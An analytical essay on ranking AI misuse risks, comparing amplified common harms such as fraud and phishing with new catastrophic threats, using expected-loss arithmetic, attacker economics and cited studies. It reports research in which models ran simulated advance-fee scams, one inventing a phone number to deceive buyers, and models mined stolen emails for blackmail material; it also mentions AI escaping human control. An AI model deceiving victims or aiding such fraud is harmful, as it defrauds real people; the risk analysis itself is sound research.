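Cyber offence shows the danger of misclassifying a risk. Most hacking that AI assists is an old crime done faster, so someone applying the net-new criterion strictly might have excluded it from testing. OpenAI tested for it, and in August 2026 it concluded from tests of Astra and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). If OpenAI had stopped testing because hacking was familiar, it would have been less likely to notice that new kinds of attack might be within reach.

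### People whom AI is already harming

One objection, made on behalf of present victims, is that people suffering now have at least as strong a claim to protection as people who might suffer later, and that the total increase in common harms may be greater than the expected new harms. If both are true, evaluators should put amplified harms first.

In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was AI-generated. Bengio and colleagues consider AI's use in scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate imagery well documented, but they found little systematic data on how common or severe it is. OpenAI also had some evidence from its own tests. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion when it stopped evaluating that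 category specifically. OpenAI had associated that level with scammers and spear phishers.

OpenAI replies that its wider safety work covers many harms below its severity bar, and that it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. ailabwatch thought dropping persuasion seemed right, despite some worry about manipulation and deception. A company can leave a harm out of one framework and still act against it. But giving risks attention in proportion to their size requires some estimate of that size, and many small increases in harm may add up to a large one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a figure of $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A million separate thefts of $2,000 would cost $2 billion in total, but no single theft would come near that figure.

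### A worked comparison

Suppose a common harm costs $10 billion a year and AI raises that by 20%, which adds $10 billion × 0.20 = $2 billion a year. Suppose AI also makes possible a new kind of attack that would cost $500 billion, and adds 0.2 percentage points to its yearly probability. That adds an expected loss of $500 billion × 0.002 = $1 billion a year. On these invented figures, the common harm comes first because AI adds twice as much expected loss through it.

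| Input | Value in the example | Value at which the two harms tie |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the common harm | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Increase due to AI | 20% | 10% |
| Cost of the new attack | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
| Added yearly probability of the attack | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

Each tie assumes that the other three inputs stay the same. Errors of less than 20% in each of the four inputs would close the gap if they all favoured the new attack, and real estimates are far less precise than that.

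Even for the common harm, which should be the easier of the two to estimate, it is uncertain how much AI added. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the FBI received about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of $632 million. Losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI associates with AI-generated media, rose from $5.8 billion in 2024 to $7.28 billion in 2025. If half of the $632 million would not have been lost without AI, then AI added about $0.3 billion. If AI caused the whole rise in cryptocurrency investment fraud, it added about $1.5 billion. The fraud ranks below the $1 billion attack in the example on the lower estimate and above it on the higher one. Neither estimate is a firm limit, because many victims never report a fraud or never learn that AI wrote the messages they received.

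The probability of the attack is even harder to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum notes that numerical estimates of frontier AI risk often come from experts rather than historical data. Waiting for data wouldn't help much. If the added risk is 0.2% a year, the chance of ten years without such an attack is about 98%, and if it is 0.4%, the chance is about 96%. Ten years without an attack would therefore barely help to tell the two rates apart, even though the difference between them is enough to make the two harms equal.

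The estimated cost of the attack could be wrong by more than any other input. OpenAI warns that a novel biological agent of the most dangerous class could cause millions of deaths. If an evaluator values each life at $10 million, one million deaths cost $10 trillion, and an added probability of 0.2 percentage points makes the expected loss $20 billion a year. The attack would then outrank the common harm unless its added probability were below 0.02 percentage points. Evaluators will therefore almost always put the new harm first if they plan for the worst case, but often won't if they plan for a modest attack. The dollar figures also leave out most of what the children in the South Korean schools suffered.

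Finally, a test is worth only the harm it helps prevent, so evaluators need to compare that harm rather than total expected losses. Suppose testing and the safeguards that follow would prevent 5% of the added common harm and 30% of the added risk of attack. That would avert $100 million a year in common harm and $300 million a year in expected losses from the attack, so the attack should come first, even though its total expected losses are half as large. The leverage argument is a claim about these two percentages. An evaluator with decent estimates of them could rank the domains without deciding whether either harm was new.

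## Raising the floor, raising the ceiling and other kinds of uplift

How much harm AI adds depends on what it gives an attacker. A novice whose experiment keeps failing needs different help from a skilled team that is short of time. AI raises the floor when it lets less skilled or poorer attackers do what only more capable attackers could do before. It raises the ceiling when it lets the most capable attackers do what nobody could do before.

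### What an attacker gets

The simplest kind of help a model can give is information. A textbook fact can be new to someone who would never have found or understood it without the model. If an attacker could have found the fact in an hour with a search engine, the model has saved them an hour but given them no new capability.

Step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting go further than general explanation. The novices who would have given up when their laboratory work went wrong needed this kind of help rather than more facts. It is usually new only to the actor, since an expert can already find the fault. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* treats such help as riskier than general explanation. On topics with both peaceful and harmful uses, the company trains its public models to offer high-level insight but withhold the detail a novice would need. This protects mainly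 against raising the floor, because a hostile expert can work out the steps alone and may want only the insight.

Savings in labour and time matter most to people who already know what to do. A model that reads a thousand stolen files overnight does work they could not have bought as cheaply before. When there is a deadline, the added speed can also let them do something they otherwise couldn't. For example, an attacker who needs six weeks to exploit a software flaw will be too late if the vendor fixes it in four, but AI could make the attack possible by cutting the work to one week.

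Lower cost can also bring in new people. Someone with $500 cannot hire a $50,000 crew, so a $500 substitute gives that person a new capability, even though the crew was always for hire. Scale is the same saving repeated many times. It produces a capability that is new to the world when no organisation could have found enough staff for the task, such as writing an individually researched letter to everybody.

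An autonomous model carries out the steps itself, so the attacker needs little skill or attention. With the right tools and access, OpenAI's Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. Some intelligence agencies presumably employ people who can already do this, so the model may only let them do it with less skill and attention. Almost everyone else gains an ability they didn't have before.

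AI can also improve target selection by picking out the richest or worst-defended victims. Careful criminals have long done this by hand. The low cost of sorting through a million people with a model is new, and the ability itself is new to actors who previously had to choose victims at random.

Discovering a method nobody had is the only kind of help that is always new to the world. Bengio and colleagues describe the first use of generative AI to design a whole genome, for a virus that infects bacteria, not people. They add that some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. Somebody would still have to make the pathogen and find out whether it worked. But once a method is public, a later model can explain it to novices, so a discovery that raised the ceiling can also raise the floor a few years later.

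### Floor and ceiling in the frameworks

OpenAI's two biological thresholds follow this division fairly closely. The High threshold, for novices and known threats, concerns the floor, and the Critical threshold, mainly for experts and novel threats, concerns the ceiling. The exception is full automation of a known threat, which is Critical but is also the extreme case of raising the floor, because an attacker would need almost no skill.

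Meta has three chemical and biological outcomes, which form a similar ladder:

1. People with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact.
2. Highly skilled people obtain high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones.
3. Highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities.

The middle outcome raises the floor for experts, who could then do what presumably only a few state programmes have managed. OpenAI's High threshold is defined only for novices, and its Critical threshold requires a novel threat except in cases of automation, so neither obviously covers this case. A model that helps experts will often, but not necessarily, help novices too.

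Microsoft considers both the attacker's skill and the threat's novelty when it grades risk, according to the comparison of company thresholds in Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025). Some help for an expert with a known threat is Medium. Meaningful help is High if it goes to an expert with a novel threat or a moderately skilled person with a known one. Critical covers help for an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat or for a low-skilled person with a known threat. OpenAI puts roughly the same low-skilled case one level below its top rating, so the two companies seem to disagree about whether raising the floor can matter as much as raising the ceiling.

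In general, developers agree more about raising the floor than about raising the ceiling. The Forum found full consensus only on measuring help to low-skilled people. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) matches OpenAI's High threshold to thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but finds no published DeepMind equivalent for OpenAI's Critical threshold.

The distinction also affects who gets access. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that it rated High but not Critical for biological and chemical risk, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Only organisations that OpenAI approves can use it. The model has the same weights as Astra, and so the same underlying ability, but it refused 9.4% of questions on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, while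 Astra refused 29.2%. Giving experts more help than the public is sensible if the main danger is raising the floor and OpenAI can tell which experts to trust.

### The four factors

The expected harm from one kind of attack in a year is

E = N × A × P × D

where N is the number of people or groups willing to try, A is the number of attempts each makes, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the harm from each success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses the same four factors. Anterola and colleagues combine the first two into a yearly number of attacks.

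| What AI supplies | Factor it mainly raises | What else it may raise |
|---|---|---|
| Information | P | N, if people who had given up now try |
| Guidance and troubleshooting | P | N, for the same reason |
| Labour and speed | A | P, if there is a deadline |
| Lower cost | N | A |
| Scale | A | D, if simultaneous attacks overwhelm the response |
| Autonomy | N | A and P |
| Target selection | D | P |
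| Discovery of new methods | D | P, if no defence exists yet |

Raising the floor mostly increases N and P, and raising the ceiling mostly increases D. Because the factors multiply, moderate increases in several of them can greatly increase expected harm. If AI doubles all four, expected harm rises sixteenfold, but a tester who measures only the chance of success will report a doubling.

A risk model can easily leave out a factor. The model in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) makes the chance of success depend on how long the attacker works, which captures gains in speed. But it holds the number of attempts each year fixed, so it excludes attempts by people who try only because AI has made the work look feasible.

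In the nine cyber scenarios of *Toward Quantitative Modeling*, no factor was consistently the main source of added harm, and AI didn't consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver, apparently because more attempts raise the risk of arrest and require more infrastructure. For ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small firms but hardly increased the number targeting large ones. These results are weak evidence because a language model playing various experts supplied most of the estimates. Human experts estimated one scenario, and their figures for the added harm were much higher.

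An illustrative calculation by Anterola and colleagues suggests that AI adds more cyber harm by raising the floor than by raising the ceiling. They estimate that AI adds $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm, 73% of it from common crimes such as phishing and ordinary malware. However, they assume that AI does not change the harm done by each successful attack, which rules out one of the main ways it could raise the ceiling. They also acknowledge that common crime's large share is a modelling choice and not an independent finding.

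### When the floor matters more

In this invented example, each person makes one attempt a year. AI makes novices ten times as likely to succeed with a weapon that kills 100 people. It leaves experts' chance of success unchanged but makes their weapon a hundred times as deadly.

| | Willing people | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 1,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 10 |
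| Novices with AI | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 100 |
| Experts without AI | 5 | 5% | 1,000 | 250 |
| Experts with AI | 5 | 5% | 100,000 | 25,000 |

AI adds 90 expected deaths through the novices and 24,750 through the experts, 275 times as many. With all other inputs unchanged, the two figures would be equal if there were 275,000 novices, if the novices' weapon killed 27,500 people, or if their chance of success with AI were about 25%.

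Smaller changes are enough if several inputs change together. With 10,000 novices and a 1% chance of success, AI adds 9,900 expected deaths by raising the floor. With one willing expert instead of five, it adds 4,950 by raising the ceiling, so raising the floor now adds twice as many expected deaths as raising the ceiling.

The original figures for experts are almost certainly too high. Five experts with a 5% chance would succeed about once every four years even without AI, and each success would kill 1,000 people. Nothing like that has happened, and Anterola and colleagues describe the rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era as effectively zero. Either far fewer experts are willing to try or their chance of success is much lower, and both possibilities reduce the lead that raising the ceiling has over raising the floor. The starting figures for novices, which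 imply one attack every ten years with 100 deaths, are probably too high as well.

The two kinds of uplift can combine. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that language models mainly lower barriers for less skilled people. He expected that combining them with biological design tools, which are AI programs that help design molecules and organisms, could raise the ceiling of harm and make that harm broadly accessible. If the 1,000 novices in the example could make the experts' new weapon with a 0.1% chance of success, they would cause 100,000 expected deaths a year, four times as many as the experts. Developers are already adding chat interfaces to design tools, though Bengio and colleagues consider the effect on overall risk unclear, particularly for novices compared with experts.

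### Who is able and who is willing

Many people who worry about AI raising the floor argue that the skill and the desire to cause mass harm rarely occur in the same person, and that AI is dangerous because it gives the skill to people who already have the desire. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a version of this argument in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes. He describes most lone attackers as disturbed individuals and thinks the unskilled ones might have gained the most from AI. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major attack when the chances are "added up across millions of people and a few years of time".

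Part of this argument holds even if experts are as willing as anyone else to cause mass harm. Suppose that one person in 100,000 is willing, that 100 million people have a basic technical background and that 20,000 are experts. That gives 1,000 willing novices and 0.2 willing experts, or one expert attempt every five years. With the other figures from the table, raising the ceiling still adds 990 expected deaths, while raising the floor adds 90. If experts are only a tenth as likely as other people to be willing, raising the ceiling adds 99, about the same as raising the floor. Lower willingness among experts can therefore change which kind of uplift matters more, but only if the difference is large.

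The historical record doesn't settle how much harm better tools would add. The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits, and infers that many groups would try it if they could. But attacks would also be rare if hardly anyone wanted to carry one out, and in that case better tools would add much less harm. Telling these explanations apart would require counting failed and abandoned attempts, many of which leave no public trace.

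The claim is weakest for people who work in organisations. Skilled people worked in the biological weapons programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa, and most were presumably not disturbed. A government or a movement can give people a motive, a salary and a justification. almauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson, who object that the field focuses too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leaves states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined.

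People's willingness to attack can also depend on the weapon. Amodei suggests that more selective biological attacks may become possible, which would give some people a motive they lack today. In that case, raising the ceiling would increase N as well as D. A careless amateur with a capable model could also cause harm by accident.

### What still stands in the way

The main objection to worrying about novices is that AI gives them information, when their real obstacles are getting materials and a laboratory and acquiring tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing the work and cannot easily write down. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that information alone may not be enough and recommends using the novice threshold mainly to decide when to do more assessment or add safeguards.

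A simple model shows how much protection these obstacles give. If an attack requires every stage to succeed, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose the novices have a 10% chance of getting the information right, a 2% chance of doing the laboratory work and a 5% chance of getting the materials. Their overall chance is 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.01%. If AI makes the information perfect, the chance rises to 0.1%, as in the earlier table, which is the most that better information can achieve. To reach 1%, the novices would need another tenfold improvement, for example in their laboratory work.

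The remaining obstacles therefore limit how high the chance of success can go, but they don't cancel the tenfold increase. That increase still matters if enough people try or if each success does enough damage. Anterola and colleagues add that some stages offer more than one route. Two independent routes with a 5% chance each give a combined chance of nearly 10%, so an estimate based on one route overstates the obstacle.

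They also expect the practical obstacles to weaken as AI moves into laboratory work. In one project they cite, an AI system designed 92 antibody fragments against the COVID-19 virus, and laboratory experiments then validated them. None of the work they cite demonstrates a complete weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) suggests that language models may already be making tacit knowledge less of a barrier, but its participants worked only at computers.

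Organisation is a different kind of obstacle. Eukaryote Writes Blog reviews a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on past weapons programmes, including those of four states and the Aum Shinrikyo cult. These programmes spent heavily for little military result, partly because secrecy made senior people dependent on what their subordinates chose to report. This problem is worst in large programmes. If AI let three people do the work of thirty, there would be fewer people to manage and fewer who could leak the secret, so AI might weaken this obstacle without teaching anyone laboratory skills.

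The number of steps in an attack also affects who is most dangerous. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled an attack as a chain of steps, with many weak actors and a few powerful ones. According to the abstract, the culprit is likely to be powerful when the chain is long, but weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits as steps are removed.

The same effect appears with invented figures for 1,000 weak actors, who pass each step 30% of the time, and five strong ones, who pass it 90% of the time. If an attack takes six steps, the weak actors have 0.7 expected successes in total and the strong ones have 2.7. An AI system that took over two of those steps entirely would raise the totals to 8.1 for the weak actors and 3.3 for the strong ones, making the weak actors the greater source of successful attacks.

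One very hard step could reverse that. Montague (2023) notes that Sandberg and Nelson recognised this limit on their conclusion. If the weak actors pass one of the four remaining steps only 0.1% of the time, their expected successes fall from 8.1 to 0.03. An evaluator who wants to know whether AI has raised the floor should therefore test the hardest step first, even if the model already does well on the others.

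## When growth in a common harm becomes a new threat

Under the net-new clause, an old crime counts as new if AI changes its scale or cost enough, but the clause doesn't specify how much is enough. The economics of the crime sometimes suggest an answer. A common harm can become a different kind of threat when it becomes profitable to target people whom criminals used to leave alone, when it grows faster than the people who deal with it can keep up, or when small losses add up until something everyone relies on stops working.

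### Victims who were not worth attacking

Most people escape most attacks because attacking them would lose money. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, noted that if two million criminals preyed on two billion internet users, there would still be a thousand users for every criminal. A criminal who wants money needs

p × G > C

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, G is the gain from a success and C is the cost of an attempt. The cost includes finding the victim and turning stolen access into cash. As *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out, a dog's name may occasionally open its owner's bank account, but learning the names of a million dogs would cost far more than they are worth.

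Herley calls an attack scalable if reaching twice as many people adds little to its cost, as with bulk spam. A non-scalable attack takes work for each victim, so reaching twice as many costs twice as much. He classes spear phishing as non-scalable, along with everything in the "Nigerian prince" scam after the first email, because somebody has to correspond with each person who replies.

Mass attacks used to reach far more people than targeted attacks could for the same money. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) describes a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. An attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage labour on each victim could reach only 386 people for $2,800. Personalising the emails might have made them 4.5 times as successful, but it would have been profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost per person.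 Targeted attackers therefore needed victims who were much richer than average and easy to recognise, and they ignored nearly everyone else.

Language models have greatly reduced the cost of targeted attacks. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put the cost of generating a personalised email at less than a cent. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) then tested such emails on 101 volunteers. Of those who received emails researched and written by AI, 54% clicked the link, the same rate as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. The study also estimated profits, assuming that a victim yields $136, that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and that the attacker's time is worth the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour.

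| | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Total cost per email | $2.75 | $0.14 |
| Chance that an email earns money | 1.27% | 1.26% |
| Expected gain per email | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Smallest gain per victim that covers the cost | about $215 | about $11 |

The expert loses about a dollar on each email, while the AI system makes $1.58. The two are equally persuasive, so the difference comes entirely from the lower cost. Thieves can now profit from attacking people from whom they could get between $11 and $215, which was too little to justify an expert's half hour.

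These profit estimates are probably too high. The 2.35% conversion rate comes from legitimate marketing, and the calculation leaves out the work of turning a click into money. It also leaves out the cost of building the system, which the study estimated at $16,120. An attacker would need about 10,000 targets to recover that cost, or 54,000 if only 0.6% of clicks paid off.

With the building cost included, going from 10,000 targets to 20,000 adds only 8% to the total, so the attack has become scalable in Herley's sense. Going from one million to two million adds 90%, because the 14 cents per email now makes up most of the total. The attack is still profitable at that size, so criminals can aim a targeted attack at everybody even if it isn't almost free.

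Fraud also used to need a person to talk to each victim. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), ten current models played a seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 simulated chats (61%), and the chats cost at most $18 in total, or 1.5 cents each. At that price, the scam would cover its computing costs if about one chat in 4,700 brought in $70.

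The buyers were also models, instructed to want the furniture and accept a delivery fee, so the 61% doesn't show how many people would pay. But even at a hundredth of that rate, one chat in 164 would succeed, far more than the scam needs. Only 21% of wary buyers paid when the seller went along with the scam. They asked for proof of who the seller was, and some seller models invented it. One model made up a phone number in 16 of these chats and got paid in all 16.

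*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026) found that models gave would-be criminals only limited actionable information. This is compatible with Squire's result, because a scammer who learns nothing from a model can still save on wages. An evaluator who tests only for information would miss this change in cost.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to hacking. Attackers mostly ignore software with few users, because a program with 10,000 users is easier to break than one with ten million, but not a thousand times easier. Ransomware, likewise, locks every victim's files because nearly everybody wants them back. A model could instead read each victim's messages and find the secret that person would pay most to keep.

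To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave models half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Without human help, a model found evidence of an executive's affair. Searching the emails for passwords and card numbers cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models, or roughly 40 to 67 cents an employee. A conventional tool cost $1.50 in total. In 2025 they considered some of their attacks too expensive to use widely, but expected that to change as models got cheaper. If prices fell ninefold a year, the slowest decline Cottier reported, a $60 search would cost less than $7 a year later.

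Other constraints can still limit an attack. Herley argued that the supply of stolen bank passwords didn't limit theft, because banks reverse most fraudulent transfers. Thieves needed "money mules", people who receive the money and send it on by a route that nobody can reverse, and each mule could make only one or two transfers. A gang with 100 mules can make at most 200 such transfers, however many victims its chatbot persuades. Squire's experiment didn't include this stage or the setup of the seller's accounts. Competition may also reduce profits, because a larger supply of stolen passwords lowers the price of each one.

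### When responders fall behind

More crime can also change the harm by overloading the people who respond to it. Suppose one fraud investigator needs a day, on average, for each case. If u is the share of the investigator's capacity in use, the average time from report to resolution is

T = 1 / (1 − u) days.

A case takes 5 days on average at u = 0.80 and 20 days at u = 0.95, though the number of cases rises by only about 19% (0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.19). Above full capacity, no average exists because the backlog keeps growing. With 1.05 new cases a day, the backlog grows by one case every 20 days.

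Delay matters most if there is a deadline. Suppose a bank can recover stolen money only if the investigator finishes within ten days. In this model, 14% of cases miss the deadline at u = 0.80, and 61% miss it at u = 0.95. Because there are also more cases, the number that miss the deadline rises more than fivefold. Many of the extra losses fall on victims of frauds that did not involve AI but were waiting in the same queue. An evaluator who multiplied the number of additional frauds by the average loss would not count these victims' losses.

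The result depends on several assumptions:

- Cases arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate.
- Handling times vary randomly around the average, with many short cases and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution).
- One investigator takes cases in order of arrival, never drops one and never speeds up.
- The queue has had time to settle.

Some of these assumptions make the slowdown look worse than it would usually be. If every case took exactly one day, the average time would rise from 3 days to 10.5. If ten investigators shared a single queue, it would rise only from 1.2 days to about 2.7. A large team's delays stay short until it is nearly at capacity, so it copes for longer but gives less warning. Real responders can also hire, automate or set aside minor cases, although setting cases aside shifts the harm to the victims in those cases.

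The same 19% growth in crime has little effect on an investigator who starts at u = 0.40, where the average case lengthens from 1.7 days to 1.9. An evaluator cannot learn which situation applies by testing a model, because the answer depends on how much spare capacity the responders have.

### Damage that builds up

An overloaded office can recover when the cases stop coming, but some damage lasts longer. Many individually tolerable harms may together weaken something hard to rebuild.

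*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies this idea to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions spread between economic, political and military systems and make one another worse.

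An invented example shows how this could happen with fraud. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 a month stop trusting phone calls from their bank after hearing about cloned voices, and 5% of the distrustful regain their trust each month. The number of distrustful people settles at 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000. If AI doubles the monthly figure to 200, the total rises toward 4,000. If the bank stops giving fraud warnings by phone once a third of the town ignores them, it will stop after about 22 months. The monthly figure stays at 200 throughout that time, so nothing seems to be getting worse. Without the warnings, every later fraud is harder to stop.

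In Kasirzadeh's own, much larger scenario, AI-driven manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and rights violations have worn down most institutions by 2040. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer believe official information, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The definition allows a modest trigger, but this scenario relies on an enormous one, and an attack on three continents' power grids would probably count as net new by itself. The scenario therefore better supports the claim that common harms make a society less able to survive a new harm than the claim that common harms could destroy it alone. That is still a reason to care about common harms. If public distrust doubled the damage from a blackout, reducing fraud beforehand would partly defend against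 cyberattack.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past societies have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Interconnection makes a global crisis more plausible but doesn't show that it would be permanent. Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that such gradual effects are too complex to predict, arguing that the model's complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to monitoring. But the need for monitoring doesn't show that monitoring would work, and Kasirzadeh doesn't specify which early signs would show that a system is close to failure.

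### Signs of a change in kind

Evaluators can find out whether a common harm has changed without waiting for a collapse. Each of the three mechanisms should leave signs that outsiders can observe, though each sign may have an innocent explanation.

| What may be happening | Sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| New victims have become profitable | Individually researched attacks on people or small firms with little to steal | Such victims have started to report more |
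| Responders have fallen behind | More cases miss a deadline each month, with the same number of staff | Cases have become more complicated |
| Trust or infrastructure is wearing down | A bank, insurer or website withdraws a service because of abuse | The service was already losing money |
| Trust or infrastructure is wearing down | Recovery takes longer after each similar incident | Budgets for repair have fallen |

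New kinds of victim will usually be the earliest sign, since attackers can change targets as soon as it is profitable. A company withdrawing a service is often better evidence, because companies seldom give up customers without a reason, but it comes late. Evaluators could avoid reading too much into one bad month by setting the criterion in advance, for example that 30% of cases miss the deadline for three months in a row.

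None of these signs proves that AI is responsible. Mai notes that incident reports rarely specify which models criminals used. Model tests can help by measuring what an attack costs with AI. If testers find that a tailored scam now costs less than a poor victim can lose, and poor victims then start to report tailored scams, the two findings together are much stronger evidence that AI is responsible than either alone.

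### Drawing a line on a smooth curve

Costs fall gradually and caseloads rise gradually, so any line between more of an old harm and a new one may look arbitrary. For profitability, at least, the line has a definite place. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, showed that attacking everyone pays when

d > C / (G + C)

where d is the share of people who would yield money and G is now the gain after costs. If 1% of people would yield money, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. In the phishing example G + C is $136, so the line is at about 2% for the human expert and 0.1% for the AI system. The estimated share is about 1.3%, which means that attacking everyone loses money with the expert and makes money with AI. The evaluator has no say in where that line falls.

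The transition is less sharp in practice, because attackers can pick their victims and don't all have the same costs. Herley gives an example in which the attacker can tell a promising target from a hopeless one 90% of the time. If an attack costs so much that the attacker can pursue only the best prospects, about 5% of the vulnerable people are worth attacking. If the cost falls a hundredfold relative to the gain, about 82% are. The number of victims keeps growing as the cost falls, so an evaluator should expect a group to become exposed over a range of costs, not on a single date.

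For responders, full capacity is a natural threshold, and a deadline can set a lower one. If cases must take no more than ten days on average, the single investigator can be busy at most 90% of the time. The objection mostly succeeds for accumulated damage. Kasirzadeh suggests setting critical thresholds from past trends, expert opinion and regular monitoring, but doesn't propose any values. An evaluator can still choose a threshold, as the bank did when it gave up on phone warnings, but doing so means judging how much damage to tolerate.

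## Estimating counterfactual uplift for a whole domain

A test usually measures how much one model helps with one task, such as finding the fault in a failed laboratory procedure. To rank biological weapons against fraud, an evaluator needs an estimate that covers every attack in each domain and everyone who might attempt one. Anthropic reports that language models sometimes beat specialists at troubleshooting virology problems, but adds that a quiz score isn't enough to determine how much AI contributes to biological risk.

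Even a good estimate of uplift for one kind of attack may not hold for the whole domain. For example, AI might affect three kinds of attack in a hypothetical domain very differently.

| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Yearly harm with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | $100 million | $110 million | 1.1 |
| Occasional | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| Rare | $1 million | $20 million | 20 |
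| Whole domain | $111 million | $150 million | 1.35 |

A tester who studied only the rare attack would report a twentyfold increase, while one who studied only the common attack would report a 10% increase. Averaging the three ratios gives 7.7, which is no better because it ignores how much harm each attack does. Across the whole domain, AI increases harm by 35%, and nearly half of that increase comes from the rare attack.

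### Six steps for judging marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes a way to judge marginal risk for one kind of misuse at a time. The paper is about open models, which anyone can download and the developer can't take back, but the steps work for other models too.

1. **Threat identification.** Name the misuse, the people who would attempt it, their resources and how they would go about it.
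2. **Existing risk.** Find out how much of this harm happens without the model.
3. **Existing defences.** List what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what the model adds, given the previous two steps. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds nothing, and a phishing email that the filters would catch anyway adds little.
5. **Ease of new defences.** Consider how defenders could respond, perhaps with the same models.
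6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion depends on, such as how quickly models improve or get cheaper.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws, and considerable for sexual images altered without the subject's consent. Such images were already common. People had made them with Photoshop for years, and a Telegram bot had used older techniques to produce over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models let people tailor the software to a particular person, and then made it easy to use without expertise. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can realistically recall them, though platforms can still remove the images and the tailored models. The marginal risk was therefore much higher for an amplified harm than for automated discovery of software flaws, which might have seemed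 a more natural subject for frontier evaluators.

Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to assess seven published studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse: spear phishing, cyberattack, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, altered intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven were incomplete. The studies of phishing, cyberattack, disinformation and biological weapons had no evidence for the fourth step, so they didn't establish that open models made things worse. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. A missing comparison also doesn't show that the risk is small, and seven studies are a small sample of a large literature.

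Kapoor and colleagues also complained that researchers often lump different threats together under "cybersecurity", although finding flaws and writing malware need separate analyses. To assess a whole domain, an evaluator would have to go through the six steps for each threat and then add up the results. The first step requires a known threat, and they acknowledge that their method can't account for threats nobody has thought of yet.

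Later work has supplied more of the missing comparisons, mostly in biology. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) still concluded that public language models did not meaningfully raise the risk of an attack beyond what the internet allowed. By 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* had found that novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet on computer-based tasks, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* had found no substantial improvement in novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures.

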